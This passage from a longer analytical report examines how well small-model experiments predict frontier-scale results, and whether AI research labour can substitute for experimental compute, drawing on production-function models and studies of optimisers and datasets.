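Small models take less compute to train because they have fewer parameters and need fewer tokens. At a constant number of tokens per parameter, a model with a tenth of the parameters takes a hundredth of the compute, and one with about a thirtieth takes roughly a thousandth.

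Some researchers skip the curves. They train every option at one small size and assume that the winner will also win at full size.

### When the curves cross

This procedure can fail if the new method improves more slowly with compute than the old one. In an invented example, the old method's reducible loss falls as C^(−0.100), the new method's falls as C^(−0.096), and the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.5 at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

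| Training compute (FLOP) | Old method's reducible loss | New method's reducible loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 2.518 | 2.400 | 1.65x |
| 10¹⁸ | 2.000 | 1.924 | 1.50x |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.589 | 1.542 | 1.36x |
| 10²² | 0.796 | 0.795 | 1.02x |
| 10²⁵ | 0.399 | 0.409 | 0.77x |

Researchers who compare an old method and a new one between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP find that the new one performs better in every test. But above about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, the old method performs better. The new method needs about 30% more compute to match what the old one achieves with 10²⁵ FLOP.

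Measurement error can hide this even when researchers fit curves to their results. Over the tested range, the new method's advantage in reducible loss shrinks from 4.7% to 2.9%. If each loss has a random error of 0.5%, the researchers' estimate of the difference between the exponents will be roughly 0.004, give or take 0.002. Even if they know the gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP exactly, the curves could cross anywhere from about 7 × 10²⁰ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so they can't tell whether the new method would help or hurt in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

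A method can also do worse than another in small models but better in large ones. The fitted curves for LSTMs and Transformers cross this way at a tiny budget. If a small experiment makes a bad method look good, the next, larger trial will probably reveal the mistake, and the company loses the cost of that trial. Researchers are less likely to notice that they have rejected a good method, because they never test it in a larger trial.

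### Optimisers that help less in larger models

AdamW has been the standard optimiser for language models for years. Researchers have proposed many replacements, often claiming that these make training 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues compared AdamW with ten alternatives in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), using models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They trained each model on one to eight times the Chinchilla amount of data, which is 20 tokens per parameter.

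An optimiser's gain is the number of tokens AdamW would have needed to reach the same loss, estimated from a fitted curve, divided by the number the optimiser used. No optimiser had a gain above 1.4x. The fastest, including Muon and Soap, treat a layer's parameters as a matrix instead of adjusting each number separately. Their gain fell from about 1.4x in the smallest models to 1.1x at 1.2 billion parameters.

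A 1.1x gain may make very little difference in practice. These optimisers need extra calculation at each step, and an extra 10% would cancel the gain. The lower loss also didn't lead to better test results. The 1.2-billion-parameter model, trained on eight times the Chinchilla amount of data, averaged 67.0% on ten tests with Muon and 67.2% with AdamW.

Wen and colleagues also fitted curves to 16 runs with AdamW and Muon. The curves predict that Muon will have a slightly higher loss than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. That would mean the curves cross above the tested range, but the researchers didn't train a model of that size to check. The Chinese company Moonshot AI, which had a lot of money at stake, reached a different conclusion and used a variant of Muon for Kimi K2, a much larger model.

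Many of the earlier claimed speedups were too high even for small models, because researchers had compared their new optimiser with a badly tuned AdamW. Several papers took AdamW's learning rate from the published recipe for GPT-3. Wen and colleagues made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters by changing the learning rate alone. Some of the claimed twofold gains may therefore have come entirely from the poor baseline.

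The amount of data also affected the ranking. Muon was the best optimiser at one to four times the Chinchilla amount, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times. Developers often train small models on far more data than Chinchilla recommends, because small models cost less to run after training. Tests at the Chinchilla ratio could therefore lead them to choose the wrong optimiser, even if model size made no difference.

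Stopping the trials early would save compute, but it can rank the optimisers wrongly. Researchers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and the loss curves of two optimisers can cross several times during that period. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing only finished runs.

A separate benchmark, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), tested optimisers on models of up to 720 million parameters and produced a different ranking, with Mars and AdEMAMix ahead of Muon. Wen and colleagues think the rankings differ mainly because of batch size, the number of tokens a model processes before each update. The most thoroughly tuned runs in that benchmark used batches of at most 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches make the updates noisier, which favours optimisers that average out noise.

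The teams probably used different batch sizes because they had different hardware. Wen and colleagues had chips equivalent to about 12 H100s, which need large batches to run efficiently, while the other team appears to have used one to eight H100s. If so, the size of a team's cluster can influence which method looks best. Frontier developers use far larger clusters than either team did.

### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

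Hyperparameters are settings, such as learning rate and batch size, that developers choose before training begins. The best values often depend on model size. Developers can try many combinations at 100 million parameters but not in a final run, so they need to predict good values from small models. If they predict badly, a good method may appear not to work at full size.

One way to do this comes from a series of theoretical papers by Greg Yang and colleagues. Their method adjusts each layer's starting values and learning rate to the width of the model, so that the setting that works best in a narrow model also works in a wide one. Another is to find the best values at several small sizes and fit a curve. Wen and colleagues used the formula

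h(N, D) = αN^(−A) · D^(−B) + β

Here h is the best value of a hyperparameter, N is the number of model parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each hyperparameter and optimiser, using 12 combinations of model size and data.

In these experiments, most hyperparameters didn't need adjusting with scale. For Muon, only the best learning rate changed noticeably. For AdamW, the best batch size, weight decay (a setting that keeps parameters from growing too large) and warm-up period changed too.

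To test the formula, they ran a full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best they found. This is encouraging, but training this model took only about five times as much compute as the largest one they had tuned at the same ratio of tokens to parameters, so the result is little evidence that the formula would hold at a thousand times the compute.

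Even an error of 0.003 matters when the gain is small. If reducible loss is about 1, a 10% gain in efficiency lowers it by roughly 0.01, so the error from imperfect settings could be a third as large as that drop. Wen and colleagues also didn't report a similar full search for Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. Muon's settings may have been slightly worse than AdamW's at that size, which would explain part of the decline in its advantage.

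### Small models are fairly good at choosing data

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well results from small models predict which training data is best. The team trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets. They trained each combination of size and dataset from three random starting points, but stopped most of the repeats of smaller models early. The 1,050 models took about 820,000 H100 GPU-hours in total.

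They measured "decision accuracy", the share of dataset pairs in which the dataset that did better in small models also did better in the billion-parameter models. They judged datasets by the models' average score across ten multiple-choice tests. Guessing at random would be right 50% of the time.

In about 80% of pairs, the dataset that produced the better model at 150 million parameters also did so at a billion. At a constant 100 tokens per parameter, the smaller model takes about 2% of the compute of the larger one. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so the smaller models gave the wrong answer for about 60. Some of these errors probably mattered little, because the two datasets were almost equally good. On some datasets, scores varied by about 2 percentage points between runs that differed only in their random starting points.

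Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting curves to several small sizes, and none gave better decisions for the same compute than simply ranking the datasets at one size. In their standard version, they first predicted loss from compute with the formula in step 3 above, then predicted test accuracy from loss with an S-shaped curve:

Acc(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Each step adds some error. In principle, curves can predict that one dataset will overtake another, which a ranking at one size cannot. The researchers often saw curves cross but found it hard to tell real crossings from random variation. The simple ranking was highly accurate, which suggests that few of these crossings changed which dataset ended up ahead.

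How well small experiments predicted what works at full size depended heavily on the test. ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, was predictable with about 100,000 times less compute than some other tests. Small models' results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, were almost useless for prediction.

For several tests, the researchers got better predictions by changing what they measured in the small models. A small model that fails every programming problem scores zero whatever data it was trained on, but the probability it assigns to the correct answer still varies. Decisions based on this probability were more than 80% accurate on five well-known benchmarks, including two of programming, with only 0.01% of the large model's compute. That is about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or five minutes on a single H100 at a quarter of its peak speed. The same measure didn't work for predicting the large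 models' accuracy on two mathematics tests.

Some comparisons in this study held across a 10,000-fold difference in compute, but its largest runs used only about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Mohri and colleagues estimated that the largest pre-training runs use 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would be about 700,000 times as much. At that scale, developers may also run out of good text and have to repeat it, which changes how useful a dataset is, as Mohri and colleagues found in their filtering experiments.

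Nobody is likely to repeat this study at full size. Checking a decision properly means training on the rejected datasets too, and 25 datasets with three random starting points each would take 75 full-sized runs. A company normally trains one large model on the data it has chosen, so even if the model turns out well, the company doesn't know whether another dataset would have been better.

### Do the best ideas need the most compute?

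In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues at XLab, the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, argue that the most valuable improvements depend most on compute. They call an improvement "compute-independent" if it gives similar gains at low and high compute. A "compute-dependent" improvement does little or even hurts at low compute but gives large gains at high compute.

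They sorted seven well-known improvements mainly by reading earlier research, and estimated each gain from published results.

| Improvement | Category | Estimated gain in training |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50x |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11x |
| Sparse attention (each token uses only some of the earlier ones) | Dependent | 4.8–7x |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when a model generates text) | Dependent | 1x |
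| Rotary encoding of token order | Independent | 1.7x |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.67x |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1x, but 2–4x faster |

The team then tested five of these on small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained each model for 50,000 steps, although the full-sized version needs around 600,000 to finish learning. To calculate the gain, they counted how many steps a modified model needed to match the ordinary model's final loss. If the modified model never matched it, they counted how many steps the ordinary model had needed to reach the modified model's lowest loss.

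| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | 0.52x | 0.96x |
| FlashAttention | 1.06x | 1.00x |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| FlashAttention, layer normalisation and rotary encoding together | 3.48x | 1.80x |

The two compute-dependent changes hurt the smaller model and made little difference to the larger one, as the team expected. However, the gain from the compute-independent changes nearly halved when the model grew from 50 million to 110 million parameters, so it isn't independent of scale, at least in this range. The combined gain of 3.5x that Sanderson and colleagues highlight comes from the smaller model.

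Two results in the table also conflict with the published losses. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418 and multi-query attention 3.535, both better than the ordinary model's 3.542. By the team's definition, both changes should have gains of at least 1x. If the losses are right, sparse attention went from the worst of the tested changes in the smaller model to one of the best in the larger one. That would support the team's theory more strongly than the gains they reported, but the experiment is weak evidence because it covers only two sizes and the inconsistency is unexplained.

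In a guest post for Epoch AI, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, team member Henry Josephson (2025) makes the bolder claim that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. He guesses that compute-dependent improvements account for about 99% of the total historical gain.

He doesn't explain how he arrived at 99%. Multiplying the estimates in the first table gives a gain of about 670x to 3,900x for the dependent improvements and 2.8x for the independent ones. The dependent gain is more than 99% of the sum of the two. But on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, its share is 86% to 89%. This is close to the 88% that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to two scale-dependent changes, although the two calculations cover different improvements.

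The claim that the largest advances needed the most compute to develop is weaker, because an improvement can help large models most and still noticeably help small ones. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge this, and write that researchers may often first identify compute-dependent improvements in small experiments. Their estimate for the Transformer is an example. They compare a Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to an older translation model that took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and did no better. One H100 at a quarter of its peak speed could finish the Transformer's training run in about four hours. The most valuable improvement on their list therefore already gave a gain of about 20x in a run that almost any laboratory could afford today.

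### What OpenAI found with GPT-4.5

Frontier developers report that ideas often fail at scale. In his post for Epoch AI, Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

This testimony is valuable because few people have seen so many ideas tested in such large models. But we can't tell from Paino's remark what share of ideas failed, or whether curves fitted to several sizes would have predicted the failures. Some of the disappointments probably had nothing to do with scale. When a company tests hundreds of ideas and picks those with the best results, some of its picks will have done well by luck, and these would tend to do worse in a second test even if the models were the same size.

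OpenAI evidently didn't think small trials were enough. In a recorded discussion of GPT-4.5, a member of the team said they'd had "a number of very large de-risking runs". *GPT 4.5*, an annotated collection of quotations from that discussion, also includes the claim that test loss improves predictably with scale. The two statements are compatible, since a company can predict the loss of an established method to within 1% and still be unable to tell which of two methods is better if they differ by less than 1%.

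The choice of test data can also mislead researchers. According to the same discussion, if the test text is too similar to the training text, a change that only helps a model memorise will seem to make it more intelligent. OpenAI found that its own internal code was one of the best tests, because it knew the code wasn't on the internet.

### The case for small experiments

Tom Davidson of Forethought disagrees with Josephson about how much large runs matter. According to Josephson, Davidson thinks that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though they can now run fewer experiments at close to frontier scale.

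If a test at one-thousandth of the final run's size reliably predicted the full-size result, a company could test 1,000 ideas with the compute needed for one full-sized run. A less reliable test would still help. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 ideas would work at full size, and that the small test is right about 80% of both the good ideas and the bad ones. Then 40 of the 50 good ideas would pass, along with 190 of the 950 bad ones. Of the 230 ideas left, 17% would be good, compared with 5% at the start. If the company instead spent the same compute on one full-sized test of a random idea, it would have a 5% chance of finding an improvement.

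A second test would help less if it had the same errors as the first. Repeating a run reduces random error, but when one method is better at small sizes and another at full size, small runs favor the wrong method every time. The company then needs to test larger models, which is why developers increase model size in stages.

In a February 2025 interview that Sanderson and colleagues quote, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, said his researchers test ideas at small scale, try the successful ones at medium scale, and then run larger experiments on those that still work. Dean hopes automation could make this search 100 times faster, but the automated tests would still need compute.

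Josephson replies to Davidson that leading companies' "small" experiments have become large. They may use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal many effects that don't show up in tiny models. If a final run takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a test at one-thousandth of that size takes 5 × 10²³ FLOP, more than all the experiments behind the original work on multi-token prediction used combined. The test would cost about $1 million at $2 per GPU-hour, on H100s running at a quarter of their peak speed.

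Both may be right. Large companies can learn a lot without full-sized runs, while developers with much less compute may not have enough for even the small tests. Extrapolation should also become easier if final runs stop growing, because developers could compare their predictions with earlier results at the same size and learn which small tests to trust. At present, each generation of models is larger than any before it, so developers have to predict results at sizes nobody has tried.

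### Which changes can developers check cheaply?

Exact speedups such as FlashAttention are the easiest to check, because they don't change the finished model. The speedup can still vary with scale. In the XLab experiment, FlashAttention cut training time from 106 to 83 minutes in the smaller model (1.28x) and from 484 to 320 minutes in the larger one (1.51x). Researchers can measure the speedup at full size by running the large model for a few steps, if they have enough chips to hold it.

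Researchers can also compare clearly different datasets using fairly little compute, as long as the final run won't repeat the data many times and the tests give useful results for small models. Hyperparameters carry over reasonably well between models of modestly different sizes. Mistakes in setting them also tend to be less serious, because researchers can adjust them again in medium-sized trials.

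New architectures and optimisers are harder to check because they can change how quickly loss falls with compute. Small runs can identify a large advantage like the Transformer's, but they can't show whether a 1.1x gain will hold after a thousandfold increase in compute. Combinations of changes are hard to check for the same reason, and at each size their total effect may differ from the sum of their individual effects.

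Small models also can't tell researchers much about methods that require a certain level of ability, such as reinforcement learning on difficult problems.

Some problems appear only on a large cluster. OpenAI had to spread the training of GPT-4.5 over several clusters because no single one had enough compute, and its engineers couldn't have used the same software as for GPT-4. They also describe tracking down crashes that happened perhaps once every hundred or thousand steps. A 100-step trial would have about a 90% chance of missing a fault that occurs once in a thousand steps. A longer trial on a few chips might still miss some faults, because they occur only when thousands of chips work together.

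## Whether more research effort can replace experiments

A developer short of chips can try to learn more from each experiment by putting more research effort into choosing and designing it. Human researchers are scarce, but a developer with an AI system that does research well could run thousands of copies. How much faster algorithms would then improve depends on how well research effort can replace experiments.

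### A formula for research effort

Economists describe such trade-offs with production functions, formulas that give the output from any combination of inputs. Most of this debate uses one with a constant elasticity of substitution:

F = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is experimental compute, L is research labour (human or AI), and F is the research effort they produce together. K and L are measured as multiples of today's amounts, so F is 1 today. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how important compute is at the start, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

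If σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes. Adding labour can then raise F without limit while K stays the same, and research could even continue without experiments. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, K^α · L^(1−α). F still has no limit, but with equal weights, 100 times the labour gives only 10 times the research effort. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and F has a ceiling unless compute grows.

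The ceiling is the value F approaches when K stays at 1 and L grows without limit. Because ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, which leaves F = α^(1/ρ). With equal weights (α = 0.5) and ρ = −0.2 (an elasticity of about 0.83), the ceiling is 0.5^(−5) = 32, so even an unlimited number of researchers would produce at most 32 times today's research effort.

| Elasticity (σ) | ρ | 10x labour | 1,000x labour | 100,000x labour | Unlimited labour |
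|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3x | 266x | 25,000x | no limit |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2x | 32x | 316x | no limit |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8x | 10x | 20x | 32x |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4x | 4.9x | 5.5x | 5.7x |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2.0x | 2x |

The ceiling also depends heavily on the compute weight, which gets much less attention. With ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 32 for a weight of one half, 7.6 for two thirds, and 243 for one third.

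More research effort may also raise the speed of progress by less than the same factor. Whitfill and Wu put F into an equation for the rate at which algorithms improve:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, θ is a constant, and φ captures whether improvements get easier or harder to find as algorithms get better. The exponent λ is at most 1 and reflects how much researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. If λ were 0.5, a 32-fold increase in research effort would make progress only 5.7 times as fast.

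### What wages and chip prices suggest

Nobody can observe the elasticity directly, so Whitfill and Wu tried to infer it from what AI companies bought. They collected 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek.

They assume that a company gets its research effort as cheaply as it can. It then buys inputs in a ratio that satisfies

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

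where w is the wage of a researcher and r is the price of compute. If compute halves in price relative to wages, w/r doubles. A company with an elasticity of 0.5 would respond by using 1.4 times as much compute per researcher, and one with an elasticity of 2 would use four times as much. The slope of a line through the data is therefore an estimate of σ.

Much of the data consists of rough estimates. Headcounts come from PitchBook, a financial data company, and include staff who do no research. Wages come from the accounts of DeepMind and OpenAI for some years, and from job postings and salary websites for the rest. Whitfill and Wu priced compute at the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using.

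In this baseline model, the elasticity is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34 (or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data). At that value, doubling w/r leads to about six times as much compute per researcher. The companies' spending on compute rose relative to wages even as compute got cheaper, which is how buyers behave when one input can easily replace another.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second model, in which a test has to be close in size to the frontier training run to be useful. It replaces K in the formula with the number of near-frontier experiments:

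E = x · K/T

T is the training compute of the frontier run, and x measures how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If they can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of the full size, x is 1,000. The estimated elasticity in this model is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments grows too.

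### Why the two models disagree

The same purchases can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose, for example, that compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, frontier runs and research compute both grow 100-fold, and the number of researchers stays the same.

| | Input: compute | Input: near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price relative to wages | 10 times lower | 10 times higher |
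| Amount per researcher | 100 times higher | unchanged |
| Implied elasticity | 2 | 0 |

An operation now costs a tenth as much, but a near-frontier experiment needs 100 times as many operations, so it costs ten times as much. Companies bought far more compute as it got cheaper, but they kept buying the same number of near-frontier experiments despite the higher price. If experiments are the input to research, rather than compute, companies seem unable to do without them.

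The real estimates also depend on the assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute. Using the wrong fraction would not affect them if the true fraction were constant, because only the constant in the equation would change, but a fraction that changed over time would affect them substantially. If research compute in the example had grown 10-fold instead of 100-fold, both models would give an elasticity of 1.

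This assumption weakens the second model most. If K is always a third of T, then K/T is always a third, and the number of near-frontier experiments is the same for every company in every year. The data therefore can't be used to test whether companies ran fewer experiments when experiments became more expensive. The estimate depends only on whether headcount moved with relative prices, after adjusting for training compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it "could be badly wrong". The model explains 98% of the variation in the data, but this is less impressive because training compute is on both sides of the equation.

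Whitfill and Wu give one reason to doubt the baseline model. They argue that if the model were right, adding training compute to the equation wouldn't change the estimate, but doing so changes it completely. However, their figure for research compute is training compute divided by three. Adding training compute therefore puts a copy of the variable they want to explain among the explanatory variables, which would shift the estimate in almost any noisy dataset.

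The baseline also has problems. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers the elasticity to 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so it could easily be 1 or less. When Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently, it is 0.89. They call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1 and so implies a ceiling, unlike the baseline. With equal weights, the ceiling would be high, at more than 300 times today's research effort.

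Better algorithms may also make the baseline estimate too high. If they make each operation more useful in experiments, the effective price of compute has fallen faster than the rental price, so companies have responded less strongly to price than it appears. If algorithms improved as fast as compute got cheaper relative to wages, an estimate of 2.58 would correspond to a true elasticity of about 1.8.

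In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, described the findings as inconclusive. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly calls the wider case for a compute bottleneck suggestive but based on shaky evidence.

The data make it hard to defend the version of the bottleneck argument that treats raw compute as the scarce input. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between labour and raw compute were 0.71 and the two began with equal weights. If compute then grew a million-fold and labour 100-fold, compute would be so abundant that a company should spend only about 2.5% of its research budget on it. AI companies actually spend most of their research budgets on compute. If compute and labour really are strong complements, the scarce input must be something that has grown much more slowly than the number of operations, such as the number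 of near-frontier experiments. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether useful experiments have to get larger as frontier models do.

### Are factories a good guide to AI research?

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he calls a rough research note, that compute probably won't impose a low ceiling on the speed of AI research. He was responding to researchers at Epoch AI who had borrowed an elasticity of substitution from manufacturing. Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 that the elasticity between labour and capital in US factories is about 0.7. If research effort and compute are weighted equally, that value would limit AI research to about six times its current speed. Davidson reports that estimates from across the economy put the substitution parameter ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, which implies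 ceilings between about 2x and 100x.

He gives several reasons not to apply these numbers to AI research. One is that the studies typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas AI systems could increase research labour by many orders of magnitude. That is a good reason to distrust a ceiling of exactly 6x or 32x, but not to expect a higher one, because the true curve could also flatten sooner than the formula predicts.

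The studies also count workers and ignore how clever or fast they are. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if a company's median researchers were as good as its best. The median answer was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, and they concern people who already have plenty of compute. But researchers' ability does matter, because better researchers may learn more from the same run, which has the same effect in the formula as more compute. If they got twice as much information from every operation, the ceiling would double.

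Davidson also points out that studies of longer periods find higher elasticities. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that businesses at first have little use for extra workers without extra machines, but later invent ways of working that make use of them. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. But as part of this, they would have to find out which small runs predict the results of large ones. They can only learn that by doing some large runs, which take the same time however fast the researchers think.

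He also doubts the economic estimates because their ceilings seem too low. He finds it implausible that an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that the speed-up would be less than thirtyfold. He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He bases this on his own thinking and conversations with AI researchers, and concedes that a sceptic could simply accept a low ceiling. The conclusion also depends on giving compute and research effort equal weight. If compute has a weight of two thirds, ρ must be above about −0.12 for the ceiling to exceed thirtyfold.

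Davidson says the exact value of ρ hardly matters within his preferred range until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but this understates the difference. With 1,000 times the labour, research effort rises 32-fold if ρ is 0 and only 10-fold if it is −0.2.

### Smaller and cheaper experiments

Davidson puts more weight on arguments about how AI research works. One is that researchers need experiments, and compute is only a means to run them. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company needs half the compute to train a model of a given ability, so it can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. An argument based on a fixed number of experiments would then be wrong.

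Whitfill and Wu's second model implies that these savings cancel out. Suppose a company has 10²⁶ FLOP a year for experiments, trains its frontier model with another 10²⁶ FLOP, and needs each test to be 1% of the size of that training run. It can run 100 tests a year. If its algorithms become twice as efficient, it can match its old frontier model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and tests for a model of that ability take half as much compute. But the company will probably use the full 10²⁶ FLOP to train a better model. This doubles the effective size of the frontier run, so the tests must double in effective size too. Each test then still takes 10²⁴ FLOP, and the company can still run only 100 a year.

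The company could avoid this by not advancing its frontier for a while. It would work on training the same model with less compute, run more tests after each success, and use the improved methods in a large run at the end. This works only if methods found in small runs still help in the large one. The savings would also be uneven, because improvements like the Transformer save a smaller fraction of compute in small experiments than in large runs.

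Davidson doubts that tests must grow with frontier models, because he thinks researchers can extrapolate from small runs. In the formula for E, learning to extrapolate further would raise x, which Whitfill and Wu hold constant. If researchers went from tests at one thousandth of the full size to equally reliable tests at one ten-thousandth, they could run ten times as many with the same compute. Better extrapolation is probably the most direct way for research effort to replace compute. It is unclear how far this could go, because researchers can predict some results well from small runs, such as which of two datasets is better, and others badly.

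His other argument is that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed, even though training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, leaving room for fewer near-frontier experiments. That is evidence against the most extreme version of the second model, in which research effort is strictly proportional to the number of near-frontier experiments. It is weaker evidence against a milder bottleneck, because the number of AI researchers grew rapidly over the same period, which could have made up for fewer experiments. Measured progress also includes gains that appeared only because training runs grew, which could hide a slowdown in the discovery of new methods.

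### Choosing experiments better

More research effort could also improve the experiments themselves. Davidson expects abundant AI researchers to come up with better ideas, design more informative tests, stop runs early and speed up every part of the software. He notes that a washing machine factory has no equivalent to running a smaller experiment, so factories may be more limited by their machines than AI researchers are by their chips.

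AI systems weren't yet good at choosing experiments in the spring of 2026, according to *MLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI systems that try to improve machine learning methods. In the standard version, an AI agent working on language model pre-training could make three full runs of a 345-million-parameter model. In another version, the agent could divide the compute from the first two runs among experiments of any size. The total compute was the same, but the five agents' results on the five pre-training tasks generally got worse. The agents were bad at deciding which experiments would be informative and what the results meant for larger models.

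This is a weakness of particular systems, and newer ones may not share it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test in which Anthropic compared its models' decisions about AI research with human researchers' decisions. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and making good individual decisions isn't the same as planning well for a limited budget. Still, the limits of AI agents in one test from May 2026 are weak evidence of how well future AI researchers could choose.

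Davidson's most general argument is that AI can improve in many ways, and researchers need only one that doesn't take much compute. If large experiments become a bottleneck, researchers could turn to better data or to better software around an existing model. The production function leaves this out, because it assumes a single process in which both inputs are essential. But the alternatives may also need a lot of compute. For example, a model that generates and checks its own training data needs a lot of inference compute. The routes that need the least compute may also offer the smallest gains or run out first.

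AI researchers need chips too. Whitfill and Wu write total research labour as

L = H + A · K_inf/c

where H is the number of human researchers, K_inf is the inference compute available to AI researchers, and c is the compute it takes to run one copy at the starting level of efficiency. As algorithms improve, A rises and the same chips can run more copies. On fixed hardware, however, any chips that a company moves from experiments to AI researchers raise L and lower K. Companies have already begun to face this choice. Cunningham and colleagues report OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding with AI had grown 100-fold in six months, though this doesn't reveal how large the share had become.

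Current models rarely include this trade-off. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides research tasks between a fixed number of people and a fixed stock of chips that run AI researchers. It notes that compute for experiments could be a strong complement to both, but leaves the division of chips among all their uses to future work.

Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. He thinks compute is unlikely to block such an acceleration early on but could well do so after the first few orders of magnitude.

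### Returns to research when compute is included

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill calculated how much difference experimental compute makes to estimates of the "returns to research". If the returns are r, doubling all research inputs eventually multiplies the efficiency of algorithms by 2^r. When progress is steady, they can estimate r from growth rates:

r = g_A / [ε · g_K + (1 − ε) · g_L]

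Here g_A is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, g_K that of compute and g_L that of staff. The number ε is the percentage by which research effort rises when compute rises by 1%. If companies spend efficiently, ε equals compute's share of the research budget. Ho and Whitfill put that share at 59% to 75% for OpenAI and used 0.67 for ε.

With g_A = 1.1 (about threefold growth a year), g_K = 1.3 and g_L = 0.85, r is about 0.96, so doubling both compute and staff would roughly double efficiency. If compute stays fixed and the elasticity of substitution is 1, only the labour part of research effort can grow, and r must be multiplied by 1 − ε, or about a third, which gives 0.32. Ten times as many researchers would then raise efficiency about twofold, compared with ninefold if compute had also grown tenfold.

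The same correction lowers all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates to below 1. In their model, software progress would accelerate on its own above that level. Some of the estimates were above 1 before the correction, including those for image recognition and language models when research effort was measured by the number of published papers.

Assuming faster algorithmic progress doesn't reverse this result. If progress is tenfold a year, which is Ho's later best guess, r would be about 2.0 before the correction and 0.67 after it. A higher compute share would make the correction larger. The 59% share is based on $700 million in salaries at OpenAI in 2024 and $1 billion for research compute. Epoch AI estimates that spending outside final training runs was $4.5 billion, which would raise the share to about 87% and cut the returns more than sevenfold. That share is probably too high, because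 it leaves out the stock that OpenAI gives its staff and counts some compute that didn't go into experiments.

The calculation also assumes an elasticity of exactly 1. If the true value is lower, there is a ceiling on what extra labour can achieve, and its returns fall towards zero as labour grows. If it is higher, the correction becomes less important over time. Budget shares may be a poor guide to ε, since companies may be spending too much on chips or too little on people.

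A commenter on Josephson's post gives compute a smaller role, guessing that algorithms would improve about half as fast with the same human researchers and a fifth of the compute. An exponent of 0.43, which the commenter derives from survey answers collected for the *AI 2027* forecast, gives almost the same slowdown. With Ho and Whitfill's exponent of 0.67, progress would be about a third as fast. If AI systems did all the research, the commenter would expect the same cut in compute to slow progress by a factor of 3.5, because a shortage of chips would reduce the number of researchers as well as experiments.

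### Experiments that could settle the question

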